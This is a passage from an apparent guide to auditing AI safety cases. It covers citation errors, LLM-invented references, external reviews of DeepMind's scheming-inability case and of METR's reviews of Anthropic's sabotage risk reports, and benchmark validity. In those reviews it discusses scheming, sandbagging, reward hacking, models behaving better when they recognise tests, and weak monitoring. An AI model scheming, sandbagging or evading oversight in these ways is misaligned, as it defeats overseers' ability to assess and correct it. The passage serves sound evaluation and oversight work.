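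Invention also took other forms. Seven papers cited conference abstracts as if they were full articles, so readers would have assumed that reviewers had seen the methods and data. Three papers cited contrary data as confirmation. The cited researchers had found no beta amyloid or its precursor in three of five patients, and only a few fibres containing it in the other two. Over the next ten years, those three citations grew into 7,848 supportive citation paths.

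The distortions also reached funding decisions. Greenberg obtained nine successful grant proposals from the US National Institutes of Health and found citation bias or invention in eight. Some applicants had used the distorted claims to justify their proposed research.

Greenberg tested whether the evidence justified the belief's authority, not whether the belief was true, and one citation network can't show how common such cases are. The findings also depended heavily on Greenberg's own reading of the papers, although a second investigator checked the extracted text and citations for 17% of them, including all those with experimental data. The study still matters to an auditor because checking one citation at a time could have missed the problem. A developer who cited one of the four reviews might have quoted it perfectly. Finding the weakness required following the citations back to the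 experiments and looking for experiments that nobody cited.

### Five sentences about opioids

In January 1980, Jane Porter and Hershel Jick published a five-sentence letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Of the 39,946 hospital patients whose records they had examined, 11,882 had received at least one narcotic. They found four well-documented cases of addiction among patients with no history of it, and concluded that addiction is rare in medical patients without such a history. They did not explain how anyone had looked for addiction, how long the patients had taken the drugs or what happened after they left hospital.

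Leung, Macdonald and colleagues (2017), in *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction*, found 608 citations of Porter and Jick's letter up to March 2017. Eleven other letters that the journal published around the same time had a median of 11 citations. Citations of Porter and Jick rose noticeably after the painkiller OxyContin came on the market in 1995. Two reviewers read each citing article separately. Of the 608 articles, 439 (72.2%) cited the letter as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 491 (80.8%) did not mention that the letter's patients had been in hospital.

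Doctors had begun to prescribe opioids for chronic pain, which patients treat at home for months or years. Porter and Jick had reported four cases of addiction, but one author, quoted by CBS News, wrote that pain patients with no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction".

Leung and colleagues believe these citations contributed to the North American opioid crisis by reassuring doctors who prescribed the drugs. Their count doesn't measure how many prescriptions the letter influenced, and the crisis had other causes. The manufacturer of OxyContin and three of its executives pleaded guilty in 2007 to misleading regulators, doctors and patients about the risk of addiction.

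An auditor who only searched the letter for the word "rare" would have found it in the last sentence and passed the citation. But the letter reported a result about hospital patients, and the citation applied it to everyone with pain. The citation also overstated the evidence, since one author used the word "studies" for a letter that was five sentences long and didn't describe its methods.

### References to papers that do not exist

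Auditors could once assume that a cited paper existed. Language models can now produce a plausible title, real researchers' names and a suitable journal for a paper that nobody wrote. When researchers asked models to suggest references in experiments between 2023 and 2025, between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references were invented, depending on the model and the task. Far fewer invented references reach finished papers, because authors catch many of them or use models for tasks other than finding references.

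Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references against scholarly databases. Some real references fail to match because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so the team measured how far the failure rate had risen above its level before language models were widely used. By August 2025, the excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles, and 0.39% in arXiv, the preprint server that most AI researchers use. It was 1.91% in SSRN, which holds working papers in social science and law. The team estimates that authors added 146,932 invented references to four archives in 2025.

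The invented references were spread thinly across many papers rather than concentrated in a few, so a mostly sound reference list can still contain some. Moderation and journal publication don't reliably remove them. About 79% of the invented references in arXiv submissions got past the site's moderators, and when Zhao and colleagues followed biology preprints into journals, 85.3% of the invented references were still there.

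A second audit, which Topaz and colleagues published in *The Lancet*, also found that fabricated references were increasing rapidly. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026), the audit found that one biomedical paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in early 2026. Topaz and colleagues did not establish that a language model wrote every fabricated reference. Some may come from paper mills, businesses that sell fake research.

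The two audits disagree by more than is apparent from their headline figures. Zhao and colleagues extracted about 51 references from each PubMed Central paper, so a rate of 0.27% works out to about one invented reference for every seven papers. Topaz and colleagues found that only one paper in 458 contained any. Part of the gap probably comes from their methods. Topaz and colleagues checked only references that had a DOI or PubMed number, the permanent identifiers of published papers, and an invented reference may have neither. Zhao and colleagues counted any rise in titles they couldn't find, which could include real documents missing from the databases.

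Topaz started the audit after an embarrassment described in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (林, 2026), a Chinese newspaper interview. Topaz had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and, knowing that chatbots invent references, had checked them all, but a journal editor still found a fake. At the time of the audit, journals had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the affected papers. Fabricated references were about 57% more frequent in review articles than in other papers, which is a problem for auditors because citation chains often run through reviews.

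The AI literature has the same problem. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three leading conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025. Half were from the most recent conference. Badalova and Mayr report that the organisers of another, ACL 2026, found references to non-existent work in more than 100 papers they had already accepted. Reports from outside academia are affected too. The consultancy KPMG published a report on AI with many such errors, according to Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...*

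Invented references are still much rarer than misquoted ones. Even by the higher estimate, about one in 370 references in PubMed Central is invented, while about one in 12 medical quotations has a major error. The rates have different denominators and cover different years, but the gap is too large for these differences to matter much. An auditor who only confirms that the references exist will miss most errors.

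### What automated checkers can do

Several free programs now look up references in scholarly databases and flag those they can't match. Badalova and Mayr tested five of them on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found 33 with a problem, such as a non-existent paper, the wrong authors or a DOI that didn't resolve.

| Program | Faulty references flagged (out of 33) | Sound references flagged (out of 71) |
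|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one faulty reference, but it also flagged half of the sound ones. A flag would mean less in practice, because nearly a third of the references in the test were faulty and most reference lists are much cleaner. Suppose a safety case has 200 references, two of them invented. At the same rates, RefChecker would probably flag both, along with about 100 real references. This would halve the auditor's reading list, but only about 2% of the flagged references would be invented.

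False alarms arise when a program misreads a PDF or when the databases don't include the work. Auditors of AI safety cases should expect many false alarms of the second kind, since the databases cover scholarly publications and developers often cite company reports and web pages. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, manually checked 464 suspicious references and confirmed only 30 as invented. One of the 30 had the title and venue of a real paper but an entirely wrong list of authors, so checking only the title would have missed it.

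None of the five programs tests whether a source supports the statement that cites it. Sarol and colleagues tried to automate that check. Their annotators compared 3,063 citations with the 100 highly cited papers being cited and found errors in 39.2%. This is well above the rates in the medical reviews, partly because the annotators also counted unclear citations as errors. The team then built a program that selected the 20 most relevant sentences in the cited paper and labelled the citation as accurate, inaccurate or irrelevant.

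The best version scored 0.59 on a measure that here is roughly the share of correct labels. GPT-4 scored 0.65 but was worse at recognising faulty citations. Neither score is impressive, because a program that called every citation accurate would have been right for at least 61% of the full collection. Sarol and colleagues ran these tests in February 2024, and current models are far more capable, so these scores don't show what a checker can do now. An auditor who wants to use a newer model should first test it on citations with known faults.

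A program that sees only the 20 most relevant sentences of a source can miss a limitation in the methods section, such as all the patients being in hospital, and a better model would not fix this. The auditor should give the model the whole source, ask it to quote the passages for and against the premise, and then read those passages in context.

### Checking a premise step by step

The auditor should first copy out the premise in full, because a reference at the end of a paragraph may belong to any of several claims. The check then has five steps.

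1. Resolve the reference. Find the document and compare its title, authors, date and place of publication with the reference. If it has several versions, find out which one the developer used. A document that no database lists may still be real, so ask the developer for a copy before calling it an invention. Also check whether anyone has retracted it, a problem that a later section covers.

2. Find the passage. Mark the sentence, table or figure that is supposed to support the premise, and don't stop at the abstract, which may leave out important limits. If there is no such passage, the citation is a dead end.

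3. Compare the passage with the premise. Check the population first: which models, tasks or people did the researchers study? Then compare the strength of the two statements, since "may" in the source often becomes "does" in the citation. Finally, list the qualifications in the source that the premise leaves out.

4. Follow secondary sources to the root source. If the passage cites another document for the finding, open that document and repeat the second and third steps. Continue until you reach the original data or reasoning. Small changes of wording can add up along the way, and a later section explains how the chance of an error grows with the length of the chain.

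5. Search for contrary work that the developer left out. Look for papers that cite the root source, especially failed attempts to repeat its result, and for other papers by the same researchers. Search for the subject of the claim as well as its wording, because a paper that contradicts the premise may describe it differently.

The last step matters even when the developer is honest. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, a psychologist recalls citing three twin studies in talks about the genetics of children's language problems. A fourth study, published in 2005, had found something very different. The psychologist had worked with its authors and knew the results well, but left it out of the talks for a year or two and noticed only when writing a review. An outsider without a settled view is more likely to remember the fourth study.

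Larch, the invented coding assistant, shows how the steps work together. One premise in its safety case is that extra attempts barely raise the scores of models like Larch, and the developer cites a published study for it. The auditor easily finds the study, which contains almost the same sentence, so the citation looks accurate so far. But the study's figures come from an earlier technical report, which is the root source.

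| | Premise in the safety case | Finding in the technical report |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Models like Larch | Three models that could not run code |
| Strength | Extra attempts barely raise scores | Scores rose by one percentage point in this test |
| Qualifications | None | The gain may be larger for models that can run code and correct their mistakes |

The auditor then searches for later work by the report's authors and finds a paper in which ten attempts doubled the score of a model that could run code, as Larch can. The developer had copied the study's sentence accurately, but the sentence was already too broad.

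The auditor should replace the premise with the strongest version that the sources support, which is that extra attempts made little difference to three models that could not run code. This version does not show that one attempt was enough for Larch, so that part of the argument now depends entirely on the outside evaluator who gave Larch ten attempts.

A premise that fails this check may still be true, and the developer should have the chance to find another source that supports it. Until they do, the premise should stay in the graph, marked as unsupported, with the disputed passage beside it so that others can judge the auditor's reading.

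If a safety case depends on a premise, a second person should compare the premise with its source without seeing the first person's verdict. In seven of the medical studies, agreement between raters averaged 0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But one study identified by Jergas and Baethge measured agreement on minor errors separately, and it was only 0.26. Two careful readers will usually agree that a source doesn't address a claim, but they are much more likely to disagree about whether a missing qualification matters. In a safety case, that disagreement may decide whether the argument holds.

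## What reviewers found in published AI safety cases

Outsiders have published only a few detailed checks of real AI safety cases. One is *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April 2026 by a team led by Stephen Barrett. It examines Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. The team traced two of the argument's premises to the support DeepMind gave for them. The closest work the team knew of was METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

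### Six reviewers and a public document

The team's six members each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They followed Assurance 2.0, a strict method that Bloomfield and Rushby developed. Bloomfield also helped plan the review and write the paper, so the paper's favorable assessment of the method comes partly from one of its inventors.

The reviewers worked almost entirely from public documents. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

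Each member first read the safety case alone and wrote down any doubts. Together, these lists already contained many of the problems that the later work developed in detail. Some doubts were never developed further, such as the objection that DeepMind had asked whether the model could scheme but not whether it was inclined to. The members had studied Assurance 2.0 the week before, so the method may have shaped even these first impressions, but those with more experience of AI and safety engineering noticed more of the problems.

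### DeepMind's argument

The argument has two branches. The first holds that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had two abilities. One is stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans. The other is basic situational awareness, which covers knowing what kind of system it is and where it is running, and being able to use that knowledge. The second branch holds that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, because it did poorly on tests of them. In outline:

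- Severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness.
- The model lacks stealth, or it lacks situational awareness.
- Therefore the model cannot cause severe harm.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but one premise is that a model needs both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm. This makes DeepMind's task much easier, because it only has to show that Gemini lacks one of them. The reviewers think that a model could cause severe harm with only one. For example, a user might put the relevant facts about the company's systems into the model's instructions, and a stealthy model would then need little awareness of its own. They recommended that DeepMind argue that Gemini lacks both abilities.

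DeepMind ran its own tests for the second branch. The first depends on published research and DeepMind's reasoning about threats, so the reviewers looked there for cited premises.

### An "expert consensus" with two sources

One premise is that a misaligned model would need at least basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. DeepMind labelled the support for this premise "expert consensus" and cited two works.

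The first is a 2022 essay by Ajeya Cotra on how a model trained with rewards could come to deceive its overseers by reasoning about its own training. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the essay supports the claim that deliberate scheming takes some situational awareness. But Cotra does not say how much awareness is enough or how to measure it, so the essay cannot justify the word "basic".

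The second is a 2024 paper by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann. They argue that situational awareness helps a model deceive its developers, but they also describe failures that don't require it. A model may exploit flaws in how its developer scores it (reward hacking). It may also learn a goal that matches the developer's intention during training but not elsewhere. DeepMind cited the paper for the point about deception and left out the other failures.

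Whether that omission matters depends on the wording of the main claim. Most of DeepMind's text is about severe harm through scheming, which reward hacking need not involve. But the top claim in DeepMind's diagram is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", which does not mention scheming. The reviewers understood that DeepMind chose the broad wording on purpose, because it expected human oversight to prevent severe harm whether or not the model schemed. Under that wording, severe harm from reward hacking would be a counterexample, and DeepMind's source describes this type of failure.

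DeepMind cited three more papers on how much awareness a model would need. Two mainly measure situational awareness and don't set a level at which it becomes dangerous. The third connects a model's knowledge of itself to its actions, which is closer to DeepMind's concern, but it only partly supports the threshold. The reviewers concluded that the sources show at most that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety.

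Two works would be weak evidence of a consensus even if both stated the premise outright. A survey of researchers or a systematic literature review could provide stronger evidence. Until then, these sources support at most the claim that a model needs some situational awareness to scheme deliberately. That premise is reasonable, but it gives DeepMind no threshold to compare its test results with.

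### Threat modelling that the reviewers could not find

DeepMind based its stealth threshold on a comparison with employees. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as those people to succeed. The premise appears in the diagram as "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm", with its evidence labelled "threat modelling and examples".

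The reviewers found a short paragraph that asserted the premise and drew the comparison with AI, but no threat model or examples. They judged this to be an intuitive analogy rather than evidence. An auditor who checked only whether evidence was listed under the premise would have missed the problem.

The analogy also assumes that companies will oversee AI at least as closely as they oversee staff, and that AI resembles people in the ways that matter to oversight. DeepMind had itself published several defeaters, or reasons to doubt these assumptions, but did not resolve them. It noted that a model can act faster than a person and may have more opportunities to cause harm, and that a company may weaken its oversight to save money.

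The reviewers then looked for counterexamples and chose two:

- On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers around the world.
- On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market within 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million.

In both cases, people with access to an important system made a bad change without needing to hide anything, and the ordinary controls failed to stop it.

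The second example, Knight Capital's loss of less than $500 million, does not meet the reviewers' own definition of severe harm. DeepMind had not defined the term, so the reviewers set a threshold of $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

The reviewers' figure for CrowdStrike also needs checking. They put the losses in the UK alone at an estimated "$2 billion or more", but the title of the news article they cite gives a maximum, "up to £2.3bn". An auditor would have to read the article to find out whether it supports both figures. The outage was worldwide, and the total damage probably exceeded $1 billion in any case.

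Both incidents were also accidents. The CrowdStrike incident refutes the premise as DeepMind wrote it, since people under ordinary oversight did cause severe harm. It is weaker evidence about sabotage, because an honest employee has no bad intention to conceal. Still, a saboteur could try to pass off a deliberate fault as a mistake, which might take far less stealth than the most skilled humans have. The example therefore casts doubt on DeepMind's threshold but doesn't show where it should be.

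### Eleven tests that amount to about three

The reviewers also asked how strongly the test results supported the second branch. In Assurance 2.0, this depends on how much more likely the results would be if the claim were true than if it were false:

likelihood ratio = P(results if the claim is true) ÷ P(results if the claim is false)

A ratio near 1 means that the results provide little evidence for or against the claim. For example, a model might fail a test of situational awareness because it is bad at using tools. That could happen whether or not the model was aware of its situation, so the failure would be little evidence that it was unaware.

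The reviewers used five grades, from strong confirmation down to disconfirmation. They decided against publishing numerical ratios because their estimates were highly subjective and the tests overlapped.

| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | How far the evidence confirms it |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth needed for real scheming | Moderately |
| The model does worse than humans on those tests | Moderately |
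| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Weakly |
| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic situational awareness | Weakly |
| The model fails those tests | Moderately |
| The model lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weakly |

The claims about test scores earned only a moderate grade. DeepMind had compared the model with very few people, and better prompting or software might have raised the model's scores. DeepMind also had no argument to rule out sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Claims about what the model could do in real use earned lower grades because the tests mostly examined it in short, isolated sessions.

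The number of awareness tests made the evidence look stronger than it was. DeepMind used eleven, but nine checked essentially the same thing, whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file. The other two each tested a different ability, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests.

Suppose, for illustration, that each independent failure doubles the odds that the model lacks situational awareness. Eleven independent failures would multiply the odds by 2¹¹, or 2,048, while three would multiply them by 2³, or 8. Nine similar tests may provide slightly more evidence than one, but anyone who treated the eleven results as independent would be far too confident.

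The five stealth tests had a similar weakness. The reviewers thought two of them meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim, while two others were weak evidence against it. The two team members who weighed the evidence said that doing so forced them to examine it from different angles, but that the grades themselves were not directly useful.

### How fair the standard was

The reviewers judged the safety case as if it had to justify a decision to deploy the model, and they set out to show that the model was not safe. By that standard, they found important gaps. For instance, DeepMind had not made clear whether "internal deployment" meant use within Google DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

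DeepMind may never have intended its paper to meet this standard. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepMind's public summary of the model and its testing, cites the safety case, which suggests the case played some part in a real decision. But DeepMind's later safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers could not tell whether the safety case had supported the release or was only research.

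They also set a standard that no argument based mainly on testing could meet. In one objection, they say that a system able to cause severe harm typically needs evidence that its probability of failure is around one in a billion. They add that no known method can show this for conventional safety-critical systems by testing them from the outside alone. If so, anyone applying that standard could have rejected DeepMind's argument without reading its citations. The problems with the two traced premises don't depend on such a high standard, since a research paper should also avoid calling two sources a consensus or promising examples that it does not give.

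*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* also has much praise for the safety case. The reviewers liked its clear main claim, which avoids the harder problem of proving that a model is aligned. They called the tests thoughtful and commended DeepMind for releasing them. They found DeepMind's paper unusually open about its argument's structure and defeaters, compared with most public justifications for releasing a model. In their view, the gaps reflect the state of the whole field. In describing the review process, they do not say how DeepMind responded to the draft.

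### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR has worked with much more private information. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic supplied unredacted drafts, its internal review and sample data from its alignment tests. Employees also answered questions in writing and on calls. METR asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming assumptions that METR expected the argument to depend on. Such a checklist is useful to an auditor because a developer may leave out an assumption that it could easily confirm or deny.

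METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and answered more than two dozen questions, which let METR resolve some doubts in private. In its answers, Anthropic disclosed that one set of experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability to carry out suspicious tasks unnoticed. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to suspect undiscovered faults in Anthropic's other experiments.

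Reviewers had narrower access for the August 2026 report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

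### Premises that METR found weak

Most of the premises METR questioned came from inside Anthropic rather than outside publications, but they had the same kinds of faults an auditor looks for in a citation.

Some evidence had little to do with the claim it was meant to support. In the pilot report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, noting that people could manipulate the model with hidden instructions or bypass its safeguards. METR replied that this was barely any evidence about reliability. An employee who is easy to fool may still be very good at the job.

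Anthropic also relied on results from an earlier model, arguing that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 in training and capabilities that it was very unlikely to have dangerous goals. METR had seen private information about the differences between the models and thought they were too large for this argument to give strong assurance. It wanted evidence from past experiments that changes of this size leave a model's behaviour much the same. In the August report, Anthropic similarly argues that experience with its previous models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the new ones.

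Expert opinion was another weak point. Anthropic's main evidence for an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do by itself was a small survey of its own employees, and METR doubted that such a survey would reliably catch a worrying new ability. Anthropic also relied heavily on the survey in its February 2026 risk report to argue that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the survey covered 16 people. METR objected to the sample size, wording and coarse answer options, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

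Anthropic misreported its own survey of 16 people by counting one missing answer as a "no", which METR classed as a significant issue. One answer matters more in such a small survey, and an auditor could find the mistake only by comparing the summary with the original responses.

METR also doubted some of Anthropic's tests. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, and Anthropic had relied on artificial scenarios without analysing this possibility in depth. Outside those scenarios, Opus 4.6 had sometimes misbehaved in minor ways that Anthropic's alignment assessment had not caught. METR marked its view as "uncertain" on Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from such an assessment.

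METR found a premise missing from Anthropic's list of claims that had to stay true for its assessment to cover later models. The missing premise was that no other major developer was using Claude at scale with weaker safeguards. Anthropic's argument that the model would not sabotage research at other AI companies depended partly on this premise.

### Agreement for different reasons

Despite these objections, METR agreed with Anthropic's overall rating each time.

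| Anthropic's argument | METR's view of the support | METR's view of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 (October 2025) | Rigorous enough in total | Agreed that the risk was very low |
| Sabotage by Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Several claims weak without more work | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible |
| Automated research (February 2026) | Inadequate | Agreed that the risk was very low |
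| Misalignment in high-stakes settings (August 2026) | Far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment | Best guess was that the risk was low |

METR generally viewed the support less favourably over time. But the reports covered different risks and more capable models, and METR's access varied, so the table doesn't show that Anthropic's reasoning got worse.

METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion of the section on automated research if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because its own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do research in key fields without people, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields. In the sabotage review, METR said its confidence was based partly on the model having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

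Anthropic could not have had this information when it released the model. Weeks of normal use are fairly good evidence that a model won't cause immediate, visible damage, but much weaker evidence about a hidden flaw in computer code or a subtle bias in safety research. Both were among the dangers Anthropic's report considered, and both could go unnoticed for much longer than a few weeks.

In October, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with the August report's rating mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In November, METR similarly agreed that the risk was low in its *Review of the "Risks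 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but found it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

An auditor in METR's position should report separately on the argument and on the conclusion. If the conclusion is believable because of outside evidence, the developer should add that evidence to the safety case as a premise, so that others can check it. Otherwise a reader may take METR's agreement as support for the staff survey, which METR considered poor evidence.

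### What changed after the reviews

The pilot report showed the clearest improvement. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version listed 3 and 9. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems in its report and answered others in writing or in conversation. The drop in the totals understates how many problems Anthropic dealt with, because METR also added some new issues. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic also told readers more about the private evidence it had used to compare its models.

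Anthropic revised both February 2026 documents after METR reviewed them, and METR then reviewed the revised versions. The section on automated research had changed, but METR still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

METR published its original and updated reviews of that section together and recommended the original because it assessed the report as METR first received it. METR did the same for the sabotage report. An auditor should likewise keep the first version of each premise in the traceability record, along with the date and wording of any correction. Otherwise, if the developer quietly repairs a premise, later readers may assume it was sound when the developer decided to release the model.

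## When a benchmark result can support a safety claim

In its safety case, Google DeepMind concluded from low test scores that a model could not cause severe harm, and most inability arguments make a similar inference. For Larch, the invented coding assistant, the argument might read: "Larch scores below the expert baseline on a benchmark of network attacks, so it cannot break into a company's network." This argument depends on six claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

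| Claim | Document that would settle it |
|---|---|
| The score is correct | Logs of every attempt, with a sample that people graded by hand |
| The questions and answer key are sound | An independent review of each question |
| The baseline is fair | The experts' instructions and each expert's score |
| The benchmark measures the ability to break into networks | A study comparing benchmark scores with success at realistic break-ins |
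| The developer tested the system it will release | A record of the model version, tools, memory and safeguards in both |
| The developer tested the model at full strength | A record of the prompts, tools, attempts and extra training tried, with the score for each |

The benchmark's authors can supply the answer-key review, the experts' scores and the validity study. The rest has to come from the developer.

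### Grading errors and wrong answer keys

Automatic grading can mark a model's correct answers wrong. CORE-Bench Hard tests whether an AI agent can reproduce scientific research by setting up the code and running the experiments. According to Aigazine, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78% on it under automatic grading and 95% after people reviewed the results. An inability argument based on the automatic score would have understated the model's performance by 17 percentage points.

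Language models now do some of this grading, and a developer can check their work by hand. *SlackBench* (2026), a benchmark of collaborative software projects, reports its developers' review of all 264 verdicts that its model judge gave on one agent's work. They agreed with 95.8% of the verdicts, or all but about 11.

A faulty answer key is harder to notice, because grading can be consistent and still wrong. The best-known case is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from dozens of subjects. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced the test because leading models already scored above 90% on popular older ones. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the research group FutureHouse found incorrect or misleading answers to about 29% of the biology and chemistry questions. The experts who vetted the questions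 spent only a few minutes on each and did not have to check the answers fully. If all of those answers were wrong, a model with perfect knowledge would score about 71% on that part of the exam.

For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had specialists and AI models check the questions and answers throughout the exam. Only 668 questions, about 27%, passed the first round. Not all the others had wrong answers, since a question could also fail for being ambiguous. The team then repaired flawed questions in a second round.

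According to The Decoder, FutureHouse has also released a smaller, vetted version of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), so the exam now exists in at least three forms. A score of 60% on one version would not mean the same as 60% on another, because the questions and some of the answers differ. An auditor who finds an HLE score in a safety case should ask which version the developer used and whether the expert baseline comes from the same one.

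### Baselines from a handful of people

Many benchmarks have no human baseline. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks presented at leading conferences up to 2024. Only 32.4% of the papers compared models with people, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

Where a human baseline exists, it may come from very few people. SlackBench's comes from three researchers, who averaged 84.5% (95% confidence interval 77.0% to 92.0%) and were allowed to use AI tools such as Claude Code. That is a sensible baseline for deciding whether an agent works as well as a modern programmer, but it doesn't show what a person can do alone, so a model could score below it and still be better than an unaided expert.

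SimpleBench tests everyday reasoning with just over 200 questions. Nine people without specialist knowledge set its human baseline of 83.7%. Its website used to say that they outperformed every model, the best of which had scored 81.9%, but the team has now crossed that sentence out. The 1.8-point gap was never strong evidence, because on a test of about 200 questions, random variation in which questions are chosen is enough to give a score like the model's a margin of error of about five points.

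### Does "below expert" survive?

Suppose the benchmark in Larch's safety case has 200 questions. Larch answers 132 correctly, or 66%. Three experts score 65%, 75% and 85%, an average of 75%, so the developer reports that Larch is nine points below the experts.

The margin of error on Larch's score, at 95% confidence, is:

1.96 × √(0.66 × 0.34 ÷ 200) = 0.066

This gives a range of about 59% to 73%, all below 75%. An auditor who treated the expert average as exact would accept the developer's claim.

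But the expert average is much less certain than Larch's score. The three scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, so the interval for the average of all such experts is:

75 ± 4.30 × 10 ÷ √3 = 75 ± 24.8

That is a range of about 50% to 100%. The multiplier is 4.30 instead of 1.96 because three scores are too few to show how much experts vary. Larch may well be below the average expert, but the data can't establish that.

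The average may also be the wrong baseline. One of the three experts scored 65%, slightly less than Larch. If that expert can break into a company's network, a score below the expert average isn't evidence that Larch can't. The developer should compare Larch with the weakest person who can do the harmful task.

Now suppose that a review finds wrong answers in the key for 20 of the 200 questions. If these errors lowered Larch's score and the experts' average equally, correcting them would not change the gap. But the experts may have learned from the same textbooks as the people who wrote the questions, and may share their mistakes. In the worst case for the developer, Larch answered all 20 correctly and received no credit, so its true score is 152. If the experts gave the key's wrong answer on 15 of the 20, then 15 of their average 150 marks were for wrong answers. Even if they answered the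 other five correctly, their true average is only 140.

| What the auditor takes into account | Larch | Expert average | Is Larch below the experts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported scores only | 66% | 75% | Yes |
| Uncertainty in Larch's score | 59% to 73% | 75% | Yes |
| Uncertainty in both scores | 59% to 73% | 50% to 100% | Not established |
| Worst case for 20 wrong answers in the key | 76% | At most 70% | No |

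The developer could fix most of this by removing the 20 faulty questions and testing more people. With 20 experts who had the same average and spread, the original gap would be nine points, give or take eight. That would be just enough to show that Larch did worse than the average expert on this benchmark under these test conditions.

### Whether the benchmark measures the ability

Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability the test is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues found evidence for it in 53.4% of the papers they reviewed. Of those they reviewed, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

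These percentages are approximate, because the reviewers often had to use their judgement. On 46 papers that two people reviewed, agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review covers conference papers, whereas some of the tests that matter most to safety cases are ones that companies and evaluators build for their own use.

Bean and colleagues give an example of how a test can miss the ability it seems to measure. AIME is a mathematics competition that bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's AIME score therefore doesn't predict how well the model will handle larger numbers.

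For an inability argument, the developer of Larch needs to show that a model with the ability would get a high score on the benchmark. Benchmark designers generally try to show the converse, that a model with a high score has the ability. Suppose a benchmark on network attacks requires every answer in a strict computer-readable format. A model that scores well probably knows how to attack a network, but a model that scores badly may know just as much and keep getting the format wrong. Bean and colleagues found format requirements of this kind in 21.1% of benchmarks, and recommend testing the formatting skill separately.

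### Lower bounds and upper bounds

A model that solves a test problem without guessing or remembering the answer is able to solve it, but it may also be able to solve problems it failed on the test. A test score is therefore usually a lower bound on what the model can do, whereas an inability argument needs an upper bound.

Rewording the questions is enough to reveal part of the difference. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested about 20 models on several versions of the same questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the median model later solved 64% of the problems it had failed when they were worded differently. The results for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, show how far apart the bounds can be:

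| How the median model did on MMLU | Share of questions |
|---|---|
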